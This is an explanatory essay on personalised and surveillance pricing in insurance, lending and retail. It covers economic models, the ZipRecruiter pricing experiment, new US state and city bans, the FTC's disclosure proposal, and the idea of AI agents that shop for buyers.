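Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied the first major scheme in US car insurance in which drivers could choose to have their driving monitored. Their data covered more than a million customers from 2012 to 2016, according to the NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who did became 30% safer while the insurer monitored them, so the scheme reduced accidents as well as sorting drivers by risk. Jin and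 Vasserman estimate large gains in profit and welfare, although many drivers were reluctant to join and the insurer had to offer big discounts. In their simulations, letting customers take the data to rival insurers left consumers worse off, because the insurer then had less reason to pay for monitoring.

Drivers chose to join the scheme that produced these gains. The FTC alleged in January 2025 that General Motors had collected location and driving data from millions of vehicles and sold it without drivers' informed consent. Fortune (2025) reports that GM recorded some drivers' data as often as every three seconds, and that some drivers saw their premiums rise unexpectedly or lost their cover. Drivers who don't know they are being monitored have no reason to drive more carefully because of it. The FTC's final order, issued in January 2026, bars GM from sharing certain data with consumer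 reporting agencies and requires it to give drivers more choice.

### Credit scores and rights to an explanation

In most US states, car insurers use credit-based insurance scores, which predict claims from late payments, debts and other information in a person's credit report. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts don't allow them in car insurance. In the UK, the FCA found that insurers used credit data, including people's history of credit searches, when setting final prices or margins.

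Lenders use credit data to predict default. On a one-year loan of $10,000, a lender that expects to lose 60% of the money in a default will lose $120 on average if the borrower has a 2% chance of defaulting, and $600 if the chance is 10%. To cover these losses, it must charge an extra 1.2% or 6%. But a higher rate makes the loan harder to repay and puts off borrowers who intend to repay, so lenders often refuse risky applicants instead of charging them more. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest that inverse selection could arise in lending too, since borrowers know their own finances but a lender may be better at predicting default from them.

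The law gives customers some access to this information. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a firm that refuses someone or charges them more because of a credit report must tell them and name the agency that supplied it. The customer can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender turns them down. In the EU, people subject to automated decisions have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that handing over a complex formula does not satisfy this right.

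In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that an insurer need not notify a new customer who would have paid the same with a neutral credit score. So if an error makes an excellent record look average, the customer can lose a discount without being told. None of these rights generally entitles customers to see how much of a premium covers expected claims and how much is margin.

### Whether prices should follow risk

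Supporters of risk-based pricing argue that it stops careful people from subsidising careless ones. Suppose a fifth of the drivers in the first example are high-risk, and the law requires everyone to buy full cover at one price. The premium is then $800. If insurers can charge each driver by risk, low-risk drivers save $300 each and high-risk drivers pay $1,200 more. In the talk *A Reverse Adverse Selection Effect Enabled by Big Data*, Spence (2021) argued that data and AI can improve markets by reducing this kind of pooling and allowing more precise products. Better data may also let insurers cover people they once rejected as too risky, though the FCA warned that other people could become uninsurable.

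Better information makes high-risk people worse off only if others were subsidising them. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's market, high-risk drivers already pay $2,000, so better information helps low-risk drivers without hurting anyone else. Where the law or insurers' ignorance has kept people in a shared pool, insurers can use the same information to charge those with the highest risks more. Herzog (2025), in *Will big data lift the veil of ignorance?*, imagines a patient with toothache whose insurer demands a large co-payment because of a dental behaviour score of 6 out of 10. Patients can at least partly control the health of their teeth, but not whether they inherit a disease. People also can't insure against being a bad risk once the insurer knows that they are one.

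Another objection is proxy discrimination. An insurer that never records ethnicity may still charge an ethnic minority more, because its model uses postcodes or occupations that correlate with ethnicity. Showing that a postcode predicts claims doesn't fully answer the objection, since the prediction may depend partly on who lives there. A few insurers told the FCA that they had changed or dropped pricing factors after finding unintended correlations with vulnerability.

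The case for risk-based prices is strongest where the data concern behaviour people can change, as with telematics, and much weaker for genes. That case doesn't justify the extra £80 George pays, because he and Fiona are equally risky.

### What a buyer's agent could do

A buyer's agent can't see an insurer's estimate of expected claims, so it can't split a single quote into cost and margin, but it can collect other quotes to compare. If George's insurer quotes £500 and four others offer about £420 for the same cover, the difference is probably margin, or a mistake in one insurer's estimate of his risk. George can save about £80 by switching without knowing which it is. In 2019 the FCA was already describing automatic switching services that used AI. An agent could also check George's credit file for errors, cancel automatic renewals and work out whether a lower premium justifies a higher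 excess (the part of a claim that the customer pays).

An agent that had seen thousands of people's quotes could estimate how each insurer's prices vary with age, address or credit history, which most customers can't do themselves. But it couldn't safely learn this by giving false answers on George's behalf, because an insurer that discovers them may refuse to pay his claims.

An AI buyer's agent cannot avoid a high premium by comparing quotes if every insurer has correctly estimated that the customer is high-risk. The agent could offer proof of careful driving, but as more good drivers do so, insurers may start to treat missing proof as a sign of higher risk. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that insurance customers can end up with no better choice than to disclose all their evidence, and might then be better off if the law prohibited disclosure.

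## The case for leaving personalised prices alone

Defenders of personalised pricing start with customers like Ben in the headphones example, who is twice as likely to buy if the shop can offer him $40 instead of charging everyone $50. In an account of Maryland's new limits on personalised pricing in food shops, the law firm Steptoe (2026) gives the similar example of a clothing retailer that sends a coupon to a customer who hasn't bought a product for months, and makes a sale it would otherwise have missed.

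The same reasoning supports a fairness argument for personalised prices. People with less money are often willing to pay less for the same thing, so a seller that prices by willingness to pay will tend to charge them less. A uniform price, by contrast, can shut out people whom the seller could serve at no loss. Chicago Booth's *Is a Fair Price the Same Price for All?* suggests personalised pricing to companies that want to do good.

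Gavin Sicard and Hal Singer, two critics of the practice, reply that a lower price doesn't necessarily leave anyone better off. If a shopper would pay at most $2.65 for a dozen eggs and the grocer charges exactly $2.65, she gains nothing by buying them. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the technology trade association CCIA, answers them in *Personalized Pricing Is Good, Actually* (2026). He argues that shops can only roughly estimate what each customer will pay, and that many will price below their estimate because a price slightly too high loses the whole sale, while one slightly too low loses a few cents.

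Wagener is right that a seller's uncertainty leaves buyers some surplus. People like Ben value the headphones at anything from $0 to $60, and cutting their price from $50 to $40 raises their average surplus from $0.83 to $3.33. But uncertainty doesn't always make a seller cautious. The shop profits most by charging people like Ben $40 and people like Ada $70, which is $10 above each group's average valuation. Raising the price for people like Ada from $50 to $70 cuts their average surplus from about $20 to about $10, so buyers as a whole lose. They could gain with other data and other customers, and economists have calculated by how much.

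### The best and worst divisions of a market

Bergemann and colleagues proved that when a monopolist charges separate prices to different groups of buyers, any combination of profit and buyers' surplus within three obvious limits is possible, depending on how the market is divided. Buyers' total surplus can't fall below zero, because nobody buys at a price above their valuation. Profit can't fall below what the seller would earn from a uniform price, because the seller could always ignore the data. Profit and buyers' surplus together can't exceed the surplus from selling to everyone who values the product above its cost.

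For the 18 buyers described earlier, this means that profit can be anywhere from $240 to $360 and consumer surplus anywhere from $0 to $120, as long as they add up to no more than $360. The best uniform price, $20, gives the seller $240 and buyers $60. The following division does as well as possible for buyers:

| Group | Buyers at $10 | Buyers at $20 | Buyers at $30 | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus |
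|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 | $10 | $120 | $100 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | $20 | $60 | $20 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | $20 | $60 | $0 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 6 | | $240 | $120 |

The seller can divide the buyers into three groups and set a price for each so that profit is the same as with a uniform price, but everyone buys and consumer surplus doubles. Group A contains all six $10 buyers and just enough of the others that the seller earns $120 whether it charges $10, $20 or $30. Group B is formed the same way from the buyers left over, so that $20 and $30 both earn $60. The remaining three buyers form group C. Low-value buyers give the seller a reason to charge a low price, and high-value buyers in the same group get that price too.

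The six people who value the product at $10 still gain nothing. All of the extra $60 goes to people who value it at $20 or $30. Sicard and Singer's point about the eggs therefore holds even in the division that is best for buyers.

The same three groups can also produce the worst outcome. If the seller charges $30 in groups A and B and $20 in group C, it still earns $240, but only nine people buy and none of them keeps any surplus. The seller has no reason in this example to prefer the lower prices, but a small change to the groups gives it one. If one $30 buyer moves from A to B and one $20 buyer moves from C to B, the seller earns strictly more by charging $10 in group A and $20 in group B. Profit is then $250 and consumer surplus is $110.

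A more serious problem is that a seller who knew enough to sort buyers in this way could charge each of them their full valuation and earn $360, so it would not choose the consumer-friendly division unprompted. A company that sells data to sellers would not choose it either, since, as Bergemann and colleagues point out, it makes the most money by selling as much information as it can. They suggest that an internet company might release a more limited version of its data for free, under pressure from regulators or for longer-term business reasons. Even then, buyers would have reason to hide their valuations, because some who value the product at $30 would pay $10 and others $20.

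A later correction does not change these results. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found counterexamples to the secondary claim that any outcome can be reproduced with only one group for each price, but showed that a small change to the definitions fixes the claim.

The theorem shows that personalised prices can either hurt or help buyers. The effect in a particular market depends on how the firm's data divide its customers, and finding that out requires an experiment.

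### The ZipRecruiter experiment

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) reports a pricing experiment with ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site that charges employers a monthly fee. In 2015 small employers paid $99. For about a month, the site instead offered each of 7,867 new small employers a price picked at random from ten between $19 and $399. Of those offered $19, 36% subscribed, compared with 24% at $99 and 11% at $399.

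Employers had to answer questions about themselves and the job before they saw a price. Dubé and Misra turned 12 of the answers, such as the state, the type of job and whether it came with medical benefits, into 133 yes-or-no variables. They used a model to estimate how each variable affected an employer's chance of subscribing and its sensitivity to price. Like Shiller, they selected variables with LASSO. They also refitted the model 100 times, giving the employers different random weights each time, to see how uncertain the estimates were. They then calculated the most profitable price for each employer, which was the one with the highest expected revenue because serving another employer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing.

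| Pricing | Monthly price | Share who subscribe | Revenue per potential customer | Consumer surplus per potential customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best uniform price | $327 | 12% | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personal prices | $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personal prices, capped at $499 | $126 to $499 | 13% | $42.21 | $93.28 |

By these estimates, personal prices would bring in 19% more than the best uniform price and 86% more than the original $99. The median personal price was $277, and 63% of employers would pay less than $327. But total consumer surplus would fall by 25%, because the minority who paid more would lose far more than the majority gained. (Xie gives the fall as 23%.) The largest losses are the least certain, because about a quarter of the personal prices were higher than any price in the experiment.

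These results give little support to the argument about access, though they are often cited in defence of personalised pricing. Personal prices would change which employers subscribed and how much they paid, but the share subscribing would stay at 12%. The combined surplus of ZipRecruiter and its customers would fall.

The 63% figure also depends on the comparison with $327, a price ZipRecruiter had never charged. Every personal price was above the original $99. Dubé and Misra defend the comparison by arguing that a maturing firm would have discovered it was charging too little, and ZipRecruiter did soon raise its price to $249. Compared with $249, even the capped personal prices reduce consumer surplus by 11%.

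Dubé and Misra then tested their prices on new customers that autumn. ZipRecruiter randomly offered small employers $99, $249 or a personal price of up to $499. Average revenue per potential customer was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personal prices. All three averages were close to the model's predictions. Personal prices brought in 10% more than the $249 price, although a difference of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.069).

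The case for personal prices is stronger if we care about how surplus is shared. Small companies with part-time staff tended to get lower prices, while larger ones that offered full-time jobs with good benefits tended to pay more. Dubé and Misra recalculated the results using averages that give extra weight to customers with little surplus. Personal prices were 1% better than the uniform price with the geometric mean. They were 39% better with the harmonic mean, which gives those customers even more weight.

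The customers in the experiment were businesses, although an earlier explainer from CCIA describes the winners as individual consumers, mainly those "on tighter budgets or with less urgent needs". The experiment therefore can't show whether poorer families would pay less.

Dubé and Misra also simulated what would happen if ZipRecruiter could set prices using only some of the employers' answers. They tried 62 combinations, and all of them left customers with less surplus than the uniform price did. The best one for customers preserved 87% of the surplus they had under the uniform price. So although Bergemann and colleagues had proved that some division of the market would benefit buyers, none of the divisions available to ZipRecruiter did. But customers kept 1.4% more surplus when the site used all its data than when it used only the answers on state, benefits and company type. A rule that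 bars firms from using some kinds of data could therefore leave customers worse off than no rule.

### When rivals have data too

The experiment treats ZipRecruiter as a monopolist. Many economists who defend personalised pricing instead rely on arguments about competition, in particular a model by Thisse and Vives (1988). *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) explains and extends that model.

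In a simple model of price competition, a street a mile long has a shop at each end. Customers are spread evenly along it, and a trip to a shop costs them $10 a mile in time and trouble. The shops sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make, and everyone wants it enough to buy it. If each shop must charge all its customers the same price, both will charge $10. A shop that cut its price would win some customers from the middle of the street, but would earn less from everyone nearby who would have bought from it anyway.

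Now suppose both shops know where everyone lives and can offer each person a separate price. For a customer who lives a quarter of a mile from the first shop, going there costs $2.50 and going to the second costs $7.50. The second shop will cut its price to as low as $0 to win her over, so the first can charge her no more than $5. Someone who lives next door to a shop still pays $10, and someone in the middle of the street pays almost nothing. The average price falls from $10 to $5, and nobody pays more than before. Distance can also stand for taste, with people at the ends of the street strongly preferring one brand.

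Two competing shops would both be better off if neither used shoppers' data to set prices. But each gains by setting personalised prices if the other doesn't, so both end up doing it. CCIA compares this to a prisoner's dilemma in which shoppers benefit.

Personalised pricing doesn't benefit every customer if more of them live near the middle of the street. Suppose the population thins out steadily from the middle to nothing at either end. More customers are then close to switching, so competition pushes the uniform price down to $5. Personal prices don't change, because they depend only on where each customer lives. Personalised pricing lowers the average price to $3.33, but the quarter of customers who live nearest the shops pay more than $5.

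Rhodes and Zhou show that this pattern is common when firms know exactly how much each customer values every product. Customers pay less when they like two products almost equally and more when they have a strong favourite. Richer customers therefore don't always pay more. Someone willing to spend a lot on either of two brands can get a low price because both sellers compete for them.

Whether personalised prices help buyers as a whole depends on market coverage, Rhodes and Zhou's term for the share of potential customers who buy from any firm. If everyone would buy at uniform prices, personalised prices reduce profits and benefit consumers, provided that strong preferences for one firm are less common than weak ones. If enough people would not buy at uniform prices, the result can reverse, because some of them value only one firm's product above what it costs to make. No rival competes for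 these customers, so the firm can charge them the most they would pay.

In one of Rhodes and Zhou's simulations with two firms, personalised prices raise profits once about 11% of consumers would buy nothing at uniform prices, and harm consumers once about 18% would. Between those points, both firms and consumers gain. In two other simulations, which assume different patterns of demand, consumers don't lose until 24% or 29% would buy nothing. The number of firms needed to protect consumers also varies. With production costs held fixed, three firms are enough in one simulation, but at least seven are needed in another.

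Wagener applies the favourable result to groceries, since nearly everyone buys them. But coverage has to be judged product by product, and many households go without strawberries when they are expensive. Wagener also argues that food retailers have little room to overcharge, because their average net profit in the US is about 2%. But that is what remains after rent, wages and other overheads, so a grocer could still charge some customers much more than it costs to supply them.

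Competition may also fail to protect customers if only one firm has good data. Suppose only the first shop on the evenly populated street knows where people live, and it sets its prices after seeing the second shop's. The second shop's best price is $5 for everyone. The first can then charge its next-door neighbour $15, because the other shop would cost the neighbour $5 plus $10 for the trip. Customers on this street still pay less on average than they would if neither shop had data. But in some of Rhodes and Zhou's simulations, consumers are worst off when only one firm has data. Rhodes and Zhou give Amazon as an example of a firm that knows far more about shoppers than the smaller sellers on its site do. They conclude that forcing such a firm to share its data, or preventing it from personalising prices, can help consumers when most people buy.

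In the long run, personalised prices also give firms the right incentive to enter a market. A new firm that can set them earns exactly what its product adds to total surplus, so it enters only when that addition covers its costs. Under uniform pricing, too many or too few firms may enter.

### Customers who don't compare

All these models assume that customers see every offer and choose the best one. Many, like George, don't. If the first shop's next-door neighbour values the product at $30 and never checks the price at the other end of the street, the shop can charge them $30 instead of $10, however little the other shop charges.

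A pricing model fitted to sales records can't easily distinguish someone who loves a product from someone who doesn't shop around, because both keep buying when the price rises. This weakens the argument that personalised prices are fair because richer people pay more. Willingness to pay may be a reasonable guide to income when everyone compares prices, but when they don't, the highest prices may go to people who are busy, ill or unfamiliar with the market, some of whom are poor. The lowest prices go to careful shoppers, who would probably have found a good price anyway.

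Shoppers also find it harder to compare offers when firms hide personal prices, often by sending them as discounts. Wagener argues that banning personalised pricing would largely mean banning discounts, and that poorer shoppers would lose most. But a shop that can target its discounts will often raise its list price too. If the headphone shop lists its product at $70 and sends Ben a $30 coupon, he seems to save $30 and Ada seems to pay the normal price. Compared with the single price of $50, Ben saves $10 and Ada pays $20 more without knowing it.

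ZipRecruiter did not publish its prices, and employers had to register before they saw one. Dubé and Misra give this as a reason most would not have learned that others paid less. Even so, the company's managers would not go above $499, mainly because they thought higher prices might damage goodwill. By Dubé and Misra's estimates, that cap reduced the loss of consumer surplus from 25% to 2%, and ZipRecruiter could still expect to earn 8% more than it would from the best uniform price. Managers have less reason to limit prices like this when customers can't tell that they are paying an unusually high price.

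## The case for restricting personal data in pricing

Supporters of restrictions argue first that customers can't bargain against a secret profile, and that those who don't know it exists won't try. Hepner (2026) told a US Senate hearing in August that surveillance pricing breaks with an old idea of fairness, that sellers should not use better information to discriminate against weaker parties. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, thinks shoppers are losing the advantage of being "essentially anonymous when the price is set", as Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*.

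Secrecy also changes how people shop. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) points out that people decide whether to compare prices partly on the assumption that everyone sees the same price. If Ada thinks $70 is the standard price for the headphones, she has less reason to look elsewhere, so competition from other shops protects her less.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, also objects that personalised pricing gives every business a reason to collect as much data as possible, to use or to sell. Even customers who get a lower price give up privacy for it, and people on low incomes are under the most pressure to accept that trade. EPIC, a privacy group, adds in *Connecticut Is Second State to Enact Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) that the practice can discriminate by race. The EFF cites the Princeton Review,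 which charged more for test preparation in some postcodes, so that Asian customers were twice as likely as others to face the higher price.

The privacy argument would justify restrictions even if personalised prices saved the average shopper money. The EFF wants a specific rule on prices, in addition to general privacy laws, because outsiders can rarely work out which data a firm used to set a price, and because many privacy laws exempt data that a firm collects from its own customers.

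### Three kinds of rule

A disclosure rule lets the headphone shop charge Ada $70 but requires it to tell her that it used her data. A ban on increases stops the shop from using her data to charge her more than its standard price, but still allows discounts. A ban on inputs stops it from using personal data to raise or lower the price.

| Rule | Ada's price | Ben's price | Expected profit from both |
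|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70 | $40 | $27.50 |
| Disclosure, if neither customer reacts | $70 | $40 | $27.50 |
| Ban on increases, if the list price is $50 | $50 | $40 | $24.17 |
| Ban on increases, if the list price is $70 | $70 | $40 | $27.50 |
| Ban on inputs | $50 | $50 | $22.50 |

Disclosure helps Ada only if she acts on it, for instance by buying the headphones for $50 at another shop. A ban on increases helps her only if something keeps the list price down. The ban on inputs saves her $20 for certain, but it raises Ben's price by $10 and cuts his chance of buying from a third to a sixth. Ada's average surplus rises by $10 and Ben's falls by $2.50.

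### What the states have passed

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counted more than 100 US bills on the subject in 2026 (*Clean-Up on Aisle Three*, FPF, 2026). Three became state laws. New York had already passed a disclosure act in 2025.

| | New York | Maryland | Connecticut | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 2025 | April 28, 2026 | June 4, 2026 | July 23, 2026 |
| In force | November 10, 2025 | October 1, 2026 | July 1, 2027 | August 1, 2027 |
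| Covers | Most businesses | Food shops of at least 15,000 square feet and food delivery services, for untaxed food | Retailers and delivery services; a lighter rule for other firms selling online | Anyone selling groceries, including household and pet supplies |
| Rule | Disclosure | Ban on increases | Ban on inputs; other firms must disclose increases | Ban on inputs |
| Main exemptions | Insurance and financial firms | Promotions, loyalty schemes, cost differences, customers who consent | Posted discounts, uniform loyalty schemes, cost differences | Public discounts on uniform terms, opt-in loyalty schemes, cost differences |
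| Enforcement | Attorney general; $1,000 per violation | Attorney general, after 45 days to fix the problem; up to $10,000, or $25,000 for repeat violations | Attorney general only | Attorney general and private lawsuits, with triple damages |

New York's act requires the label "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Yang's *Making Sense of New Surveillance, Dynamic, and Algorithmic Pricing Laws* finds it unclear whether the act covers discounts. FPF gives February 1, 2027 as the starting date of Connecticut's law, probably because the state changed the law several times in 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* traces the operative text to a later act that takes effect on July 1.

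Maryland's ban is the narrowest of the three. It calls personalised pricing "dynamic pricing" and covers only a higher price for a single consumer. Greenberg Traurig note that legislators dropped earlier wording that would also have covered a "group of consumers". Pricing models usually work on groups, so a grocer could argue that it had never set a price for one person. Maryland also lets a firm offer a price in exchange for personal data if the customer consents (Bershteyn, Lent and colleagues, 2026, *Maryland Becomes the First State to Restrict Surveillance Pricing*). The EFF opposes such exchanges in principle.

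New Jersey's law covers fewer products than Connecticut's but gives shoppers more power to enforce it. Governor Mikie Sherrill defended the law by objecting to companies charging some families more for the same product by "secretly using their personal data", according to States Newsroom's *States begin banning 'surveillance pricing' that uses personal data to charge more* (2026). The state will also block new electronic shelf labels in food shops for a year starting in February 2027 while it studies them.

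### Bills that stalled, and two cities

New York's legislature voted on June 4, 2026 to replace the disclosure act with a much stricter law, the One Fair Price Act. It would ban firms from using algorithms to vary prices between customers based on personal data, and from collecting or selling data for that purpose. Penalties would rise to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for later ones, or the firm's profits from the violation if those are larger. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill as of November 13, Smalley reports. She has until the end of the year, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Midyear Personalized Pricing Roundup* (2026). She can also sign it on condition that the legislature amends it, and supporters fear she will use this power to weaken the bill.

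Colorado Governor Jared Polis vetoed HB26-1210, a bill that would have restricted the use of personal data to set prices and wages. He thought it was too broad and worried that it would stop firms from offering lower prices.

California's AB 2564 got further, passing both houses. It would have banned retailers from setting customised prices with data gathered through electronic surveillance, and let consumers sue for an injunction and legal fees. But the Assembly still had to vote on the Senate's version by midnight on August 31, the last day of the session, and the bill missed that deadline. Novak (2026), in *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*, adds that the next session starts on December 7 and that nobody knows whether the bill will return.

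Cities have also moved to ban the use of personal data in pricing. Lynch (2026) reported on October 5, in *Seattle Mayor Wilson signs first-of-its-kind grocery pricing law*, that Seattle's mayor had signed a ban covering groceries. On November 12 the New York City Council voted 44–5 for a ban that applies to businesses generally, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation and exemptions for genuine discounts. Its sponsor, council speaker Julie Menin, rejected objections from companies such as Uber, according to *Julie Menin's surveillance pricing ban passes the council* (Tissera, 2026).

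### The FTC's proposal

On August 19, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy based on disclosure. The agency acknowledges that Congress has not given it power to ban personalised pricing outright, and relies instead on its general power to stop unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh.

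The FTC argues that hidden personal prices are likely to fail one or both tests where people expect a single price. A shopper who doesn't know about them can't avoid them by switching shops or browsing privately. Firms could also achieve any benefits of personal prices openly. Insurance and credit are different because customers already expect prices to depend on the person.

The proposed disclosure goes well beyond New York's label. The firm should explain what the price is based on and which types of data it used. It would probably be enough to tell Ada that the shop estimated her willingness to pay from her past purchases on the same account, if that were true and complete, but calling her price "specially selected" would probably mislead her. The FTC takes no position on whether some personal prices are unfair even when firms disclose them fully. The statement would not bind anyone, so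 the FTC would still have to prove each case under existing law.

Leaders of the House Oversight Committee (2026) welcomed the FTC's proposal. Campaigners were less pleased, although EPIC (2026) and other groups had asked the FTC in February for a rule requiring disclosure. The Center for American Progress wants the agency to limit harmful uses of data and give people control over how firms use their data in pricing (*5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing*). Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports objects that shoppers shouldn't have to read a detailed disclosure for every item (IAPP, *FTC proposes enforcement policy on personalized pricing tools*).

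Since May 2022, a 2019 amendment to the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell consumers when they use automated decision-making to personalise a price. Sellers don't have to explain how they do it, and the duty doesn't apply to dynamic pricing. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act that may go further, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so any new duty is probably years away.

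### Whether labels change anything

A label like New York's gives shoppers little to act on. Ada and Ben would both see it, but neither could tell from it who was paying more. The OECD tested notices about personalised pricing in laboratory experiments in Ireland and Chile, published in 2021. The notices did little to help people recognise personalised prices and had no significant effect on what they bought. People may behave differently when spending their own money on the weekly shop, but the result supports Gedye's objection.

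Labels may do more to change sellers' behavior. Research cited by the FTC found that people consider prices set for individuals less fair than prices set for groups, and the catalogue experiments described earlier show that angering customers can cost a firm money. A firm that must disclose its personal prices may decide that they aren't worth the trouble. Instacart ended its price tests about two weeks after the investigation into them became public, admitting that they had left some people "questioning the prices they see", according to FoodNavigator's *Feds threaten prosecution over undisclosed digital surveillance pricing* (2026). But Instacart was responding to national news coverage that included figures for particular shops and for eggs. A line of small print on every page would attract much less attention, especially if every competitor had one too.

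Connecticut's label, "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", is more useful to Ada because it shows that her data raised the price. But it is also easier to avoid, because a shop that raises its list price for everyone and then sends discounts to selected customers never has to display it.

### Discounts from a raised list price

A firm can rewrite any set of personal prices as one high list price with personal discounts, as with Ben's $30 coupon. A ban on personal price increases therefore restricts the firm only if something else keeps the list price down. Catherine Blakespear, a California state senator, made the same point in support of AB 2564, describing customised prices that firms have "inflated and then artificially discounted".

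Raising the list price has a cost when the shop can't recognise everyone. Suppose people like Ada and Ben visit the headphone shop in equal numbers, but some of them block its tracking. With no law, the shop would charge these strangers $50, while charging recognised customers like Ada $70 and those like Ben $40. Under a ban on increases, it must charge strangers and recognised customers like Ada the same list price. If the shop recognises fewer than three in eight visitors, its best list price is between $50 and about $53, and the ban works much as intended. If it recognises more than that, it does best to list the headphones at $70 and send coupons to the people like Ben it recognises. Ada then gains nothing from the ban, and the strangers, who include the people who tried hardest to protect their privacy, are worse off because their price has risen from $50 to $70.

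Rivals' advertised prices and the risk of putting off new customers would hold the list price down. Existing law offers limited help. The FTC cites a 1965 Supreme Court case, *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive*, for the rule that a firm may not advertise a reduction from an inflated price at which the product doesn't ordinarily sell. But Ada and the strangers pay $70, so the shop's list price is genuine. The shop would break the rule only if nearly everyone had a coupon.

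The broader laws deal with this more directly. New Jersey bans price differences based on personal data, whether they raise or lower the price, and exempts discounts only if their conditions are public and uniform. Connecticut lets a retailer offer discounts to win back lapsed customers only if it prominently posts the discount and its terms, so Ada could at least find out that some people pay $40. New York's pending bill would ban using personal data to set either the reference price or the final price.

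These laws all regulate the price of a given product, so none of them clearly prevents steering. The EFF nonetheless counts one example of steering, Orbitz's treatment of Mac users, as surveillance pricing.

### Who would lose discounts

Retailers' main objection is that bans will take discounts away from people who rely on them. Rachel Michelin, president of the California Retailers Association, said that AB 2564 put at risk "the discounts and rewards programs" that customers choose to use. Blakespear replied that companies offered coupons for most of modern history without surveillance pricing. The bill exempted loyalty schemes, discounts for broad groups such as pensioners, and offers whose conditions anyone could meet, so it would still have allowed much of what Michelin described.

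An effective ban would rule out Ben's private coupon, and a public one may not replace it. If the headphone shop posts a $30 coupon that anyone can claim, Ada can claim it too. The shop expects to make $20 if both pay $40, which is less than the $22.50 it makes by charging everyone $50, so it would rather drop the coupon. A public coupon is profitable when customers who would have bought anyway don't bother to claim it. Retailers are therefore right that an effective ban would raise some people's prices. Polis faced the same difficulty in Colorado, since any rule that stops a firm from charging one person more than another also prevents it from offering the other a discount.

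It is harder to say how many of the losers would be poor. The FTC's hypothetical examples include a grocer charging households with several children more for milk, a food delivery company charging more to people who can't easily leave home, and a taxi app charging more to people who haven't installed a rival's app. None of these traits is a sign of wealth. A ban would lower prices for these customers but raise them for people like Ben, and the American laws are too new to show which effect is larger. The closest measured comparison is the UK's ban on price walking in insurance. It lowered motor premiums slightly on average, but new customers lost many of their introductory discounts.

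In the ZipRecruiter simulations, customers were slightly worse off with a partial limit on data than with no limit, but they did better under a uniform price than in either case. The simulations are therefore a weaker argument against a full ban on using personal data in pricing than against a partial limit.

### Enforcement so far

The best-known penalty came before any of these laws. In 2022, Target paid $5 million to settle a suit that California prosecutors brought under the state's ordinary consumer protection law. They alleged that Target charged customers more when their phones showed they were at a store. After the Instacart tests became public, the attorneys general of California and New York opened investigations, according to Kiowa County Press' *Why surveillance pricing bans are suddenly gaining traction this year*. Class actions in New York and Washington, D.C. rely on wiretapping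 and consumer protection laws.

The new laws have barely been in force long enough to be tested. New York's disclosure act is the oldest, and summer 2026 reviews by Greenberg Traurig and Frankfurt Kurnit mention no penalty under it. Maryland gives firms 45 days after a warning to fix the problem, so the state could not have brought a case before mid-November even if it had sent a warning the day its law took effect. A grocer may reasonably conclude that it can break the law until it receives a warning and then stop.

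Private lawsuits could be a stronger deterrent, but New Jersey's courts will have to decide what a shopper has lost. If Ada's headphones were groceries, her loss could be either $30, the difference between her price and Ben's, or $20, the difference between her price and the one the shop would have charged everybody. Shoppers must also discover the violation before they can sue, and they generally can't see what anyone else pays.

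Regulators can get round that problem by demanding a firm's records. On October 28 the FTC (2026) ordered the airlines Delta, United and JetBlue, the taxi apps Uber and Lyft, the delivery firms DoorDash and Instacart, and the retailers Walmart and Target to describe the "inputs, tools and procedures" behind their prices and, where relevant, their pay for gig workers (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). The orders are part of a market study and are not accusations of lawbreaking. Each company has 45 days to reply, so the answers are due by mid-December (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*).

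## The case for AI agents that work for buyers

The new state laws limit what sellers may do with personal data or require them to disclose that they use it. Supporters of buyers' agents would rather strengthen the buyer's position. Ada doesn't need to know why a shop charges $70 for headphones if her agent finds the same pair for $50 elsewhere. Ben can also keep the private coupon he would lose under an effective ban.

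In *Algorithmic Consumers* (2017), the law professors Gal and Elkin-Koren noted that most legal writing on commercial algorithms was about the ones sellers use. They considered software that would act for buyers at every stage of a purchase, from noticing a need to paying. In one of their examples, the software combines readings from sensors on a pet and in its food bag with data on seasonal illnesses, and orders more food when the bag runs low. They pointed out that such software could use the same data that sellers use to predict what a customer wants. Earlier prototypes, from two projects at MIT's Media Lab between 2000 and 2002, let shoppers state their preferences on price and warranties, negotiated with sellers, and asked the shopper to confirm any deal.

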